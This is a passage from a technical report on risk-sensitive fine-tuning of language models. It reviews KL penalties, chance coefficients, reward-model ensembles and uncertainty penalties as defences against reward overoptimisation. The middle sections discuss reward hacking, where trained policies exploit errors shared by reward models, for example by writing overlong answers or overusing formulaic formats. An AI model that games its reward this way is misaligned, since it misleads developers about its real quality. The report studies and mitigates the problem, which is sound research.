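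*Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2012) added a hidden quantity. Participants reached for a target that they saw clearly, saw only as a brief blur or did not see at all. In some blocks, a force made movements to one side harder. When the target was clear, people aimed at it regardless of the force. As their uncertainty grew, they aimed further towards the easier side, and all but one participant showed this pattern. A fixed preference for less effort would have shifted their aim by the same amount in every condition. In the theory's terms, their beliefs were optimistically distorted towards convenient target positions, and this distortion disappeared when the target was clear.

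The most direct test used a version of Ellsberg's paradox. One urn contains equal numbers of balls of two colours, and another contains an unknown mixture. Around 70% of people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins, although no single belief about the unknown urn can justify both bets. Ortega and colleagues reproduce this preference in a decision tree that treats all 101 possible mixtures as equally likely beforehand but gives the unknown mixture a negative inverse temperature.

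Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016), in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*, measured the preference for the known urn while varying how much people knew about the unknown one. They showed 16 participants between 0 and 100 balls from the unknown urn. When a blue ball was drawn, the participant had to push a handle against resistance. In the key trials, the balls shown were split evenly between the two colours, so both urns offered the same expected payoff. With no balls shown, 13 of the 16 participants significantly favoured the known urn, and the group's preference weakened as more balls were shown.

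The researchers fitted two models to each person's choices. The first had only α, which measures how consistently the person chose the better option. In the second, they added a parameter they call β, which measures the person's attitude to uncertainty. The researchers rejected the first model in favour of the second (p < 0.01). The two-parameter model also did better than a three-parameter version of a standard economic theory in which people consider several prior beliefs.

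This comparison rejects neutrality towards uncertainty, but not the tied rule. A tied model, which would set the inverse temperature for beliefs to −α, also predicts a preference for the known urn, and the researchers did not fit one. A second task with the same participants is harder to reconcile with the tied rule. They had to hit one of two bars, one fully visible and the other partly or wholly covered. When the second bar was wholly covered, 13 of the 16 participants significantly preferred it. Eleven people who had avoided uncertainty with urns sought it with bars. When both bars were visible, participants chose the larger one more than 87% of the time, so α must have been positive, and the tied rule would then make them avoid the covered bar.

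A further experiment traced the reversal to how the uncertainty looked. People still preferred the covered bar when a computer drew the outcome, so that their own aim no longer mattered. The two-parameter model can fit each task with a different β, but it does not explain why β changes between displays. It also failed when the researchers reversed the payoffs so that smaller bars were better. Most people then avoided a completely covered bar but preferred a partly covered one, and no single value of β can produce both choices.

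## Separate parameters for the policy and for chance, and what equal ones make easier

The planner in the previous section has one coefficient for the policy and another for doubt about an unknown world. Chance with known odds can have its own coefficient too. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) work out this case for control engineering in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. They also explain that giving the two penalties equal weight, as many earlier methods did, makes the problem much easier to solve. But equal weights also make the agent seek risk, so this convenience doesn't justify tying the two coefficients when the aim is to make a language model cautious.

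### Two penalties and two alternating steps

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, and chance picks the next state s′. Bhole and colleagues let the policy depart from a reference policy, and let an artificial set of transition probabilities, τ, depart from the true ones, P. Each departure has its own KL penalty. Real transitions still follow P, and the agent uses τ only for planning.

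Their formulas minimise costs, with a weight λP for the policy and λS for the transitions. Both weights are inverse temperatures, and a negative λS makes the agent risk-averse. To translate, replace each cost with minus a reward, λP with 1/β and λS with −κ. Here κ is the chance coefficient. It works like the pessimism coefficient θ but applies to known chance instead of doubtful rewards, so a positive κ is risk-averse, zero is neutral and a negative κ is risk-seeking. The objective becomes

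max over π, min over τ of { E[total reward] − β KL(π || π_ref) + (1/κ) KL(τ || P) },

where the average runs over the sequences of states and actions that π and τ produce together. If κ is negative, the minimum over τ becomes a maximum.

The solution works backwards from the final state, alternating between two formulas. The first gives the value of an action and the second the value of a state:

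Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/κ) log E_P[ exp(−κV(s′)) ],

V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(Q(s,a)/β) ].

The first formula applies the entropic risk measure to the next state, which the agent cannot choose. The second is the usual certainty equivalent for the agent's own choice, and the optimal policy is π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). (A summary table in the paper prints λS in the policy's formula for the general case, but the theorem and its proof have λP.)

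A gamble from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the effect of κ. One action always earns 1. The other is equally likely to earn 1 or lose 6, for an average of −2.5. Suppose the reference policy takes each action half the time and β = 1.

| Chance coefficient κ | Value of the gamble | Win probability used in planning | How often the policy gambles | Policy's actual mean reward |
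|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-averse) | −5.31 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 0 (neutral) | −2.50 | 50% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| −1 (risk-seeking) | 0.31 | 99.9% | 33% | −0.17 |

The familiar forms of control are special cases of the two formulas:

| Form of control | KL coefficient β | Chance coefficient κ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Risk-averse | Approaches 0 | Positive |
| Risk-seeking | Approaches 0 | Negative |
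| KL-penalised and neutral about chance | Positive | Approaches 0 |
| KL-penalised with equal weights | Positive | −1/β |

Bhole and colleagues remove the policy's penalty by setting the reference policy equal to the policy being optimised. This has the same effect as letting β approach 0, provided that the reference policy can take every action.

The two coefficients also have different effects when training is repeated. Suppose a developer solves the KL-penalised problem, makes the result the new reference policy and solves the problem again with the same κ. Bhole and colleagues prove that no round makes the policy worse on the objective without its KL penalty. In the gamble, ten rounds at β = 10 give the same policy as one round at β = 1, so β only affects how quickly the policy changes, while κ determines which policy it approaches. If the sure action earned 0 instead of 1, repeated rounds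 would lead to a policy that always gambles at κ = −1 and one that never gambles at κ = 0, whatever the value of β.

### The linear equation

The two formulas are hard to solve for long problems because each takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials, with a different scale inside. When κ = −1/β, the scales match. Define z(s) = exp(V(s)/β). The first formula then gives exp(Q(s,a)/β) = exp(r(s,a)/β) E_P[z(s′)], and putting this into the second gives

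z(s) = E_ref[ exp(r(s,a)/β) E_P[z(s′)] ].

This equation is linear in z, with no logarithm or maximum. For other values of κ, the inner average has to be raised to a power, as in the planning formula of the previous section, so the equation is not linear. These values include κ = 1/β, the counterpart of the tied rule.

Applying the linear equation repeatedly turns it into a single average over whole runs:

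z(s) = E_ref[ exp(total reward from s onwards / β) ].

Control theorists call this a path-integral solution. To estimate V, a developer can run the reference policy many times, average the exponentials of the total rewards, and multiply the logarithm of that average by β. The developer can do the runs in parallel and needs no model of the transitions.

Solutions for several goals can also be combined. If exp(final reward/β) is a weighted sum of the corresponding terms for each goal, z is the same weighted sum of the goals' separate solutions, and the optimal policy is a mixture of their policies. The mixture weights change from state to state and are larger for goals that look more attainable. But the combined reward is a soft maximum. With two equally weighted goals and β = 0.1, a final state that scores 1 on one goal and 0 on the other has a combined reward of 0.93, while one that scores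 1 on both has a combined reward of 1. The method therefore suits an agent that may achieve either goal, but not a developer who wants answers to be both helpful and safe.

Bhole and colleagues call equal weights "mathematically necessary" for having these properties together. This holds within their family of KL penalties, but Dvijotham and Todorov had already found a linear equation for risk-averse agents in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), by replacing the KL penalty on control with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. In their simulation, a risk-averse controller kept a point mass on the lower and broader of two hills, where a random push was less likely to dislodge it, while a risk-seeking controller chose the taller, steeper hill. However, their agent picks the probabilities of the next states directly, and a language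 model can't control some of these, such as the probability that a website fails to load.

### Why equal weights seek risk

The last row of the gamble table, with β = 1 and κ = −1, is the case of equal weights. The policy gambles a third of the time and loses money on average, although a sure reward of 1 is available. Lowering β does not help, because it also makes κ = −1/β more extreme. The policy still gambles about a third of the time as β approaches 0. It would also gamble about as often if the possible loss were 600 instead of 6.

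Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains this behaviour. The approach he reviews uses the success probability exp(r/β), as Hahami and colleagues' optimistic derivation does, but here the uncertainty comes from chance rather than from a doubtful reward. The agent infers which actions it would probably have taken, given that it succeeded. In the gamble at β = 1, the sure action and a winning gamble both earn the highest possible reward, so they always succeed. A losing gamble succeeds about once in 1,100 times. A third of the successes are therefore gambles, and almost all of those gambles are wins. A policy that copies the actions in the successful runs gambles a third of the time, but copying the actions does not make its gambles win more often.

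Paster and colleagues found this failure in trained models that predict which action leads to a requested reward. When its target was the best reward it could get, such a model averaged −0.02 on their gambling task, where an average of 1 was possible. More data would not have helped. They then grouped past runs so that the groups carried no information about luck, and labelled each run with its group's average reward. This raised the gambling score to 1.0. It also raised scores from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against a random opponent and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

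Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values when fitting the policy, which gives κ = 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction. Bhole and colleagues relate the choice to the direction of a KL divergence. The successful runs form a target distribution that contains wins but hardly any losses. Minimising the divergence of the policy's runs from this target heavily penalises the losses that gambling would produce, so the policy mostly avoids the gamble. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, which is the case of equal weights, only requires the policy to cover the runs in the target, including the lucky ones.

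### A risk parameter from Rényi divergence

*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) starts from the same target distribution but fits the policy with a Rényi divergence of order 1 + η, where η is a separate risk parameter that is positive for a risk-averse agent. Its formulas fix β at 1 and use a uniform reference policy. The resulting recursion has the same form as Bhole and colleagues', with η = κ, or η = βκ for other values of β. Risk-neutral control is the limit η = 0, conditioning on success is the limit η = −1, and η = 1 corresponds to the tied rule.

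They tested the method by training controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, then lengthening the pendulum from 1 to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Controllers with a larger η lost less performance, and only the one with η = 0.02 kept nearly the same distribution of costs. The neutral controller developed a new cluster of very high costs at the longest length.

This is weak evidence for the theory. Ito and Kashima selected one controller for each η, and the standard version of this pendulum is random only in its starting position. They prove that η does not change the optimal policy when transitions are deterministic, so the differences probably come from the approximations in training or from the choice of controllers. The experiment does illustrate how arbitrary it would be to tie the two parameters. Training failed when η was above about 0.03 or below about −0.03, because the exponentials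 became unstable, and η = 1 is more than thirty times the upper limit. The workable range depends on the scale of the costs.

At the optimum, every response has the same penalised reward, so there is no spread for the risk parameter to act on. This is the indifference result from the game with the implicit adversary. It explains the proof about deterministic transitions, which is surprising at first because the policy is random and the objective penalises spread.

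Ito and Kashima also derive a variant that measures the policy's randomness with Rényi entropy. In that variant, η changes the value of later choices, so it can affect a policy that makes several choices in a row even when the transitions are deterministic. However, η still does not measure doubt about the reward of a finished response.

### When the chosen token fixes the next state

Text generation has deterministic transitions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, describe it this way: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with the token added. The average over next states then has only one term, so

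−(1/κ) log exp(−κV(s′)) = V(s′),

and κ cancels. Put another way, any τ that sometimes led to a different text would incur an infinite KL penalty, so the imagined chance has no freedom to be kind or hostile. Risk-averse, neutral and risk-seeking control all give the same policy.

A language model therefore gets the linear equation and the sampling formula without becoming risk-seeking. Brantley and colleagues use the formula to estimate V in advance from eight answers by the reference policy, so they need only one new answer per problem at each training step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with their method scored 76.2% on a standard test after 11 hours, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO after about 20 hours each. Zhou and colleagues train a second model to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference policy would get from each partial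 text. This distribution doesn't depend on the KL coefficient β, so developers can change β when the model generates text, without retraining.

Even here, estimating V from samples can fail. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight sampled answers will all be wrong 99% of the time, and the estimate of V will then be 0 at any β, although the true value at β = 0.1 is 0.31.

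Since κ has no effect on text, a second parameter has to act on the reward. One can treat the true reward as a random step after the final token. Applying the first formula to that step, with θ in place of κ, gives the effective reward. Everything before that step is deterministic, so the sampling formula works for any θ once effective rewards replace the total rewards. In the earlier example with routine, ambitious and poor answers, β = 4 and θ = 1 give V = 0.28. Choosing θ separately therefore keeps all the computational advantages, provided the developer can calculate an effective reward for each response.

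### Tools and users with random replies

This changes when something other than the model adds to the text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) contrasts preference fine-tuning, where the episode ends after one response, with agent training, where the next state also depends on tool results, user messages and feedback from the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the effects of an agent's actions are typically unknown beforehand and may be irreversible.

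The usual extension of the KL penalty is neutral about this chance. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) train models that write code, read the interpreter's reply and continue. They treat the replies as random, average the reward over them and apply the KL penalty only to the model's own actions, which corresponds to κ = 0. In training, they mask the interpreter's text so that the model does not learn from words it did not choose. An interpreter usually gives the same reply to the same code, so this task involves little chance, though replies from a search engine or a user are less predictable.

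When the environment's replies are random, the sampling formula no longer gives the neutral value. It averages exp(total reward/β) over the model's choices and the random replies together, so it gives the value for κ = −1/β. In the gamble at β = 1, the formula gives 0.71, while the neutral value is 0.34. To get the neutral value, a developer has to average the rewards over several replies to the same action before taking the exponential, which requires more runs or a model of the replies.

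Pass-or-fail rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it. If each of two actions leads directly to a reward of 1 or 0, the one more likely to succeed ranks first at every κ, but the strength of the preference still varies greatly with κ. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 45%, and the reference policy takes them equally often. At β = 0.1, a neutral policy takes the reliable action 90 times as often as the other, and the policy with equal weights takes it only twice as often. Fine-tuning only on successful transcripts also gives a ratio of 2 to 1, because it keeps each action in proportion to its success rate.

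An agent that uses tools and has a learned reward may therefore need κ as well as β and θ. If a server fails to come back after one restart in twenty, κ determines how much that known risk counts against restarting it.

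## Penalising disagreement among reward models alongside a KL penalty

When a language model writes a single response with no tools or random replies, only β and θ are left to choose. Several teams have trained models with both a KL penalty and a deduction for uncertain rewards. They chose the size of the deduction separately from the KL coefficient, and the earliest team tried several values of each, though none set out to test the tied rule.

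### Turning several scores into one

A reward ensemble gives each response several scores, which must be combined into one for training. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to do this: taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The last is the effective reward for a normal distribution, with λ = θ/2.

Suppose five reward models score a response at 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.14.

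| Rule | Pessimism coefficient θ | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1 | 0.73 |
| Exact entropic formula | 100 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | Infinity | 0.10 |
| Mean minus 50 × variance | 100 | −6.20 |

The minimum and the variance make sense only if the reward models share a zero point. Human comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt fits the comparisons equally well. Suppose one model gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 2, while another gives them 11 and 11.5. The variance is 25 for A and 22.6 for B. At λ = 0.5, the variance penalty favours B by 1.2, mostly because the two models use different zero points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small term to the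 training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

### A variance penalty with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of reward ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. They repeated the gold-reward experiment with public models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In most experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

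With PPO and no KL penalty, both the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A policy trained on one reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and its performance suffered significantly.

This twentyfold difference overstates the contribution of pessimism, because it compares five reward models with one. Averaging five models removes some errors even at θ = 0, so the mean is a fairer control than a single model. With noisy labels, the best final score came from a KL coefficient of 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the two pessimistic rules. With clean labels, the best coefficient was 0.01 for every method, including the single reward model.

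Coste and colleagues varied both the KL coefficient and λ, though apparently one at a time. At every KL coefficient they tried, the pessimistic rules matched or beat the average final score of the single reward models, and their advantage was largest when the KL penalty was small. They also found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, and named 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to θ = 0.2 and θ = 1. Under the tied rule, the best θ should halve whenever β doubles. Testing this would take a grid of runs that vary both coefficients together.

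With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew by only about 20% during training when λ was 0.1, compared with a 2.5-fold rise under the mean. Even this weak deduction kept the policy away from responses on which the models disagreed. A KL coefficient of 0.01 reduced the final variance only slightly. The low variance under the deduction is partly true by construction, because the policy was trained to keep it low, so the gold reward is the better measure of success.

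The main PPO comparison averages three seeds, and the other PPO curves use one each. The seeds repeat the policy training but apparently not the reward model training, and repeating the latter may matter more. Reward models trained on identical labels differed in how badly a policy could exploit them. In one set of five, the model with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with better losses did.

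### Holding the distance fixed

PPO runs with different rules can end at different distances from the reference policy, so a better final score may mean only that the policy stopped closer to the distance at which the score peaks. Coste and colleagues' other experiment, which uses best-of-n sampling, largely avoids this problem. The reference policy generates n responses, and the ensemble picks the one with the highest effective reward. For long responses, which seldom repeat, this moves the policy about log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference, whatever the selection rule or the value of θ. At their largest n, 12,500, the distance is 8.4 nats.

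With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or a variance penalty with λ = 0.5. Pessimism therefore has an effect that does not come from staying closer to the reference policy, but its effect on the final result was fairly small. The table gives the results with noisy labels, as the share of cases in which the gold model scored the final response higher than one obtained with a single reward model.

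| Method and size of each reward model | Mean of five | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million parameters | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion parameters | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, the variance penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points to the win rate from averaging alone. Win rates had a standard deviation of about 1 point across the single reward models, so only the gain with the smallest reward models is clearly larger than that variation. With PPO, the penalty added 7 or 8 points, possibly because PPO moves the policy to responses on which the reward models disagree more. But how far the policy moves is not fixed in the PPO runs, so θ may not account for the whole gain.

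### A variance weight of 50

At β = 0.01 (θ = 100), the tied rule gives λ = 50. This is 500 times the weight used in the variance measurement and 100 times the weight that worked best for best-of-n sampling.

Poor calibration is unlikely to explain the gap. Reward models trained on the same labels probably differ from one another less than they differ from the truth. If the true variance were four times the ensemble's, λ = 0.5 would correspond to θ = 0.25, which is even further from 100.

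However, the experiment does not show that strong pessimism fails, because Coste and colleagues also succeeded with the minimum score, which is more pessimistic than the entropic formula at any finite θ. With five scores, the exact formula at θ = 100 gives a reward at most (log 5)/100, or about 0.016, above the minimum. A developer who applied the tied rule exactly would therefore have trained on almost the same rewards as in those successful runs.

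The normal shortcut, which Hahami and colleagues recommend as the default, is much more likely to cause trouble. The lowest of five scores is never more than two standard deviations below their mean. The shortcut has no such limit, and at λ = 50 it deducts 25 standard deviations from a response whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the earlier example it gives −6.2, although the lowest score is 0.1. A policy trained on such rewards would mostly minimise the variance of the scores.

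These results show that a designer can prevent overoptimisation with a θ far below 1/β. They give little evidence about which θ is best, because both small values and the worst case worked. Tests with a larger or better-calibrated ensemble might show a difference.

### What the KL penalty adds

The pessimism coefficient θ determines a path of optimal policies that starts at the reference policy, and the KL coefficient β determines how far along that path the policy goes. If real training works the same way, changing β should move a policy along one curve of gold reward against distance from the reference policy, and changing θ should produce a different curve.

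Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on distance, which fits this prediction for β. Because a KL penalty also widened the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward, they used none in their other experiments. PPO already limits how much each update changes the policy, which slows its drift from the reference. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

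For θ, the best evidence at matched distances comes from Eisenstein and colleagues. They trained policies at several KL coefficients, each roughly to convergence, and found that better reward models, including ensembles, improved the trade-off between reward and distance. They combined the ensemble's rewards using the mean and the median as well as the mean minus one standard deviation, so the improvement comes partly from averaging.

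They criticise Coste and colleagues for tracking reward and distance within each training run, because partway through a run another policy at the same distance might have a higher reward. This criticism matters less if Gao and colleagues' result holds, because in their experiment extra learned reward at a given distance did not raise the gold reward.

Another difficulty is that Coste and colleagues measure distance under PPO by averaging half the squared log ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which is close to the KL divergence only when the policies are similar. If the log ratio were 10 for every response, the divergence would be 10 but the estimate would be 50. Their PPO distances, which go up to about 150, are therefore hard to compare with those in other papers or with the 8.4 nats of best-of-n sampling.

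A simple model from Gao and colleagues helps show when a variance penalty can be useful. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, each extra point of learned reward brings an average of 0.8 points of true reward, so more optimisation always increases the true reward on average. The fall in gold reward must therefore come from another pattern of errors, such as larger errors on unusual responses. A variance penalty can reduce the harm from these errors if the reward models disagree about those responses.

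### Errors that every reward model makes

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If five reward models overrate a response by the same amount, their variance is zero, so the deduction is zero at every θ, and the minimum of their scores is also too high by that amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models have in common by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Each set of 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models fine-tuned from different language models each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models fine-tuned from the same language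 model were more likely to overestimate the same responses.

Ensembles whose members were built from different starting models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent every failure. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

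A KL penalty still limits the harm from such errors, because it restricts movement towards any response, whether or not the reward models disagree about it. This may be why Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty as well as pessimism. It is also a good practical reason to keep both coefficients, because β offers some protection against errors that the uncertainty estimate misses and that θ therefore cannot address.

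The variance penalty did not prevent a factual error in one of Coste and colleagues' sample answers. The question was which airport is closest to Seattle. The answer from the policy trained on one reward model repeatedly described Seattle-Tacoma as "a major hub". The answer from the policy trained with the variance penalty was less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

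### Better estimates of uncertainty

Researchers have responded to shared errors by making ensembles more varied or by measuring uncertainty in another way. A full ensemble also takes more compute, since it requires training and running several reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including several output layers on one shared network and reward models whose weights are averaged into a single model. Averaging the weights may make the reward more reliable, but it leaves no disagreement for θ to apply to.

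*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains five small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, on top of one shared model. An extra term in the training loss encourages the adapters to differ. The estimated uncertainty rose more gradually with this term than without it. Without it, the uncertainty rose quickly when the policy began to change and then did little to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimised policy.

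Their objective has separate coefficients for the KL penalty and for uncertainty. They argue that the KL penalty is weak against bad responses that the policy rarely gives. For example, if the reference policy gives a bad response once in 1,000 attempts and the current policy gives it once in 2,000, the KL term adds 0.69β to the response's reward. If the reward model also overrates the response, training will make the response more likely. A deduction for uncertainty can counteract this.

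Zhai and colleagues deduct a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. Deducting β₂σ is the same as using θ = 2β₂/σ, so the implied θ is lower for more uncertain responses. Because β₂ has no unit, the deduction doubles if all rewards double, and the designer has to change only the KL coefficient. This removes the main argument for tying pessimism to β, which was that a tied θ adjusts automatically when the reward's scale changes.

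In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation experiment, averaged over four seeds, training on the ensemble's mean led to overoptimisation, and adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated it. The full method also reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF while staying closer to the reference policy. The comparison with the mean is more informative, because ordinary RLHF used a single, fully trained reward model. They do not state the values of their two coefficients, so their results cannot be compared with the tied rule. They also warn that the penalty may be too harsh on good responses that differ slightly from the training data.

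Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only one reward model. Its last layer turns a list of numbers describing the response, the embedding e, into a score. They estimate the uncertainty of that score as

b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M summarises the embeddings in the human comparison data and b sets the overall level of pessimism. The estimate is large when a response's embedding is unlike those in the data. It does not rely on disagreement, but it covers only errors in the last layer. If the embedding itself leaves out something people care about, the estimate will not show it.

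Their method, AdvPO, also changes the adversary, which must choose one last layer for all responses. The planning formula discussed earlier allows a different reward function for each response. Suppose M is the identity matrix and two responses have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Separate adversaries would each deduct b from their response's reward. A single adversary can deduct only 0.71b from the average reward of a policy that gives each response half the time, because no single change to the last layer is the worst for both. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. They reduce the pessimism further by comparing the policy's responses with a set of acceptable reference answers.

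They chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by checking that uncertainty stayed stable and reward on validation prompts was high. They set the KL coefficient to 0 in their gold-reward experiment, where AdvPO reduced overoptimisation, and to 0.05 in their experiment with human preferences. They did not vary b² and the KL coefficient together.

The settings can interact even when a designer chooses them separately. In Zhang and colleagues' training method, deducting uncertainty made the rewards smaller and slowed learning, so they scaled the reduced rewards back up. Unless the KL penalty is scaled up too, this has the same effect as lowering β, so a designer who raises b also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

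### Later comparisons

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles, a KL penalty and a new method, BSPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of three sizes. Most of the existing methods overoptimised, including ensembles of four reward models that took the minimum reward or penalised variance.

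Response lengths suggest that the reward models shared an error. With the variance penalty, responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under PPO with no penalty at all. If all four reward models favoured long answers, the variance penalty would have done little to stop this growth. Responses were shorter when the minimum of the four rewards was used.

BSPO estimates how likely each token would be in the data used to train the reward model. It gives tokens with a probability below 0.0001 a fixed low value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In this report's terms, BSPO is extremely pessimistic about unfamiliar text and neutral about the rest. In three PPO runs, the reward model was less accurate on unfamiliar text, agreeing with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons between responses made up of familiar tokens but only 58–62% when the responses contained unfamiliar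 ones.

Dai and colleagues also trained policies with several KL coefficients. With a KL penalty alone, the gold reward rose reliably only near the reference policy, while with BSPO it kept rising farther away. This supports treating distance and reward uncertainty separately, since some distant responses were still similar enough to the reward model's training data for it to score them reliably.

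The ensembles' failure is harder to interpret. It seems to contradict Coste and colleagues' results, but Dai and colleagues used a larger policy and different data, and they do not report λ. They also do not make clear whether the ensemble runs had a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues found necessary to end overoptimisation. Dai and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than the alternatives, as is the case in most papers that introduce a method.

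More recently, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, SignCert-PO, with others including a variance-penalised ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate under the gold model in most settings. It needs only one reward model, and calculates how much that model's last layer would have to change before a response went from above its group's average score to below it, or the reverse. The smaller that change, the less weight the response gets in training.

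Unlike θ, SignCert-PO moves doubtful scores toward the group's average. Suppose one response scores 0.5 above the average and another 0.5 below it, and their embeddings are equally far from the group's average embedding. If the method moves the first score to 0.3 above the average, it moves the second to 0.3 below. A variance penalty would lower both. SignCert-PO therefore makes training less responsive to doubtful scores, whether they are above or below average, much like a KL penalty that is stronger for doubtful responses. Its success is evidence for judging each response's reliability separately, but not for lowering uncertain rewards.

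### Gold models and human judges

Most of these experiments use a gold reward model in place of people, so they may overstate how well an ensemble would work in practice. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes did not consistently favour any style of answer. If human labellers consistently prefer longer or more confident answers, every reward model can learn the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues did.

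The choice of gold model also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their larger evaluator on the same comparisons as the reward models, so its errors may resemble those of the reward models. They therefore also used a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. In their question-answering experiment, Zhai and colleagues used a gold model with 3 billion parameters, smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward model. They chose it because it had been trained on more data, but it is not obviously a better evaluator.

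Dai and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge and a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o preferred the PPO policy to the initial model 51% of the time after 79 training steps and 47% after 158. It preferred the policy trained on the ensemble's minimum 53% and then 52% of the time, and the BSPO policy 58% and then 62%. Pessimism prevented most of the decline, but the policy trained on the minimum was barely better than the initial model.

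Zhang and colleagues come closest to a human evaluation. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair of responses in both orders, and had three people decide whenever its judgments conflicted or were ties. On summaries, AdvPO beat PPO 75% of the time and lost 18%. Much of this margin came from AdvPO's use of reference answers. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% of the time and lost 39%.

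Their most useful comparison for separating β from θ put two policies head to head, without reference answers. Both had a KL coefficient of 0.05, but only one had a deduction for each response's uncertainty. The policy with the deduction won 50% of 100 summary comparisons and lost 30%. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 33.5% and lost 27%. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 3% of the time for summaries and more than a quarter of the time for dialogue. These probabilities account for chance in the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs.

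## Risk parameters for the spread of outcomes

A model can answer most prompts well and a few very badly even when every answer is scored exactly. Several teams have added a parameter to fine-tuning for this kind of outcome risk, some alongside a KL penalty and some without one. The spread they measure comes from differences between prompts and from the policy's sampling, whereas the ensembles in the previous section measure uncertainty about the reward of a fixed response.

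### The average of the worst outcomes

Most of these methods use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose ten equally likely outcomes have rewards of −6, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, with a mean of 1. At α = 20%, CVaR is the average of −6 and −1, or −3.5. It is −1.5 at α = 40% and equals the mean at α = 100%. A policy that always earns 0.5 has a lower mean but a higher CVaR at every α up to 80%.

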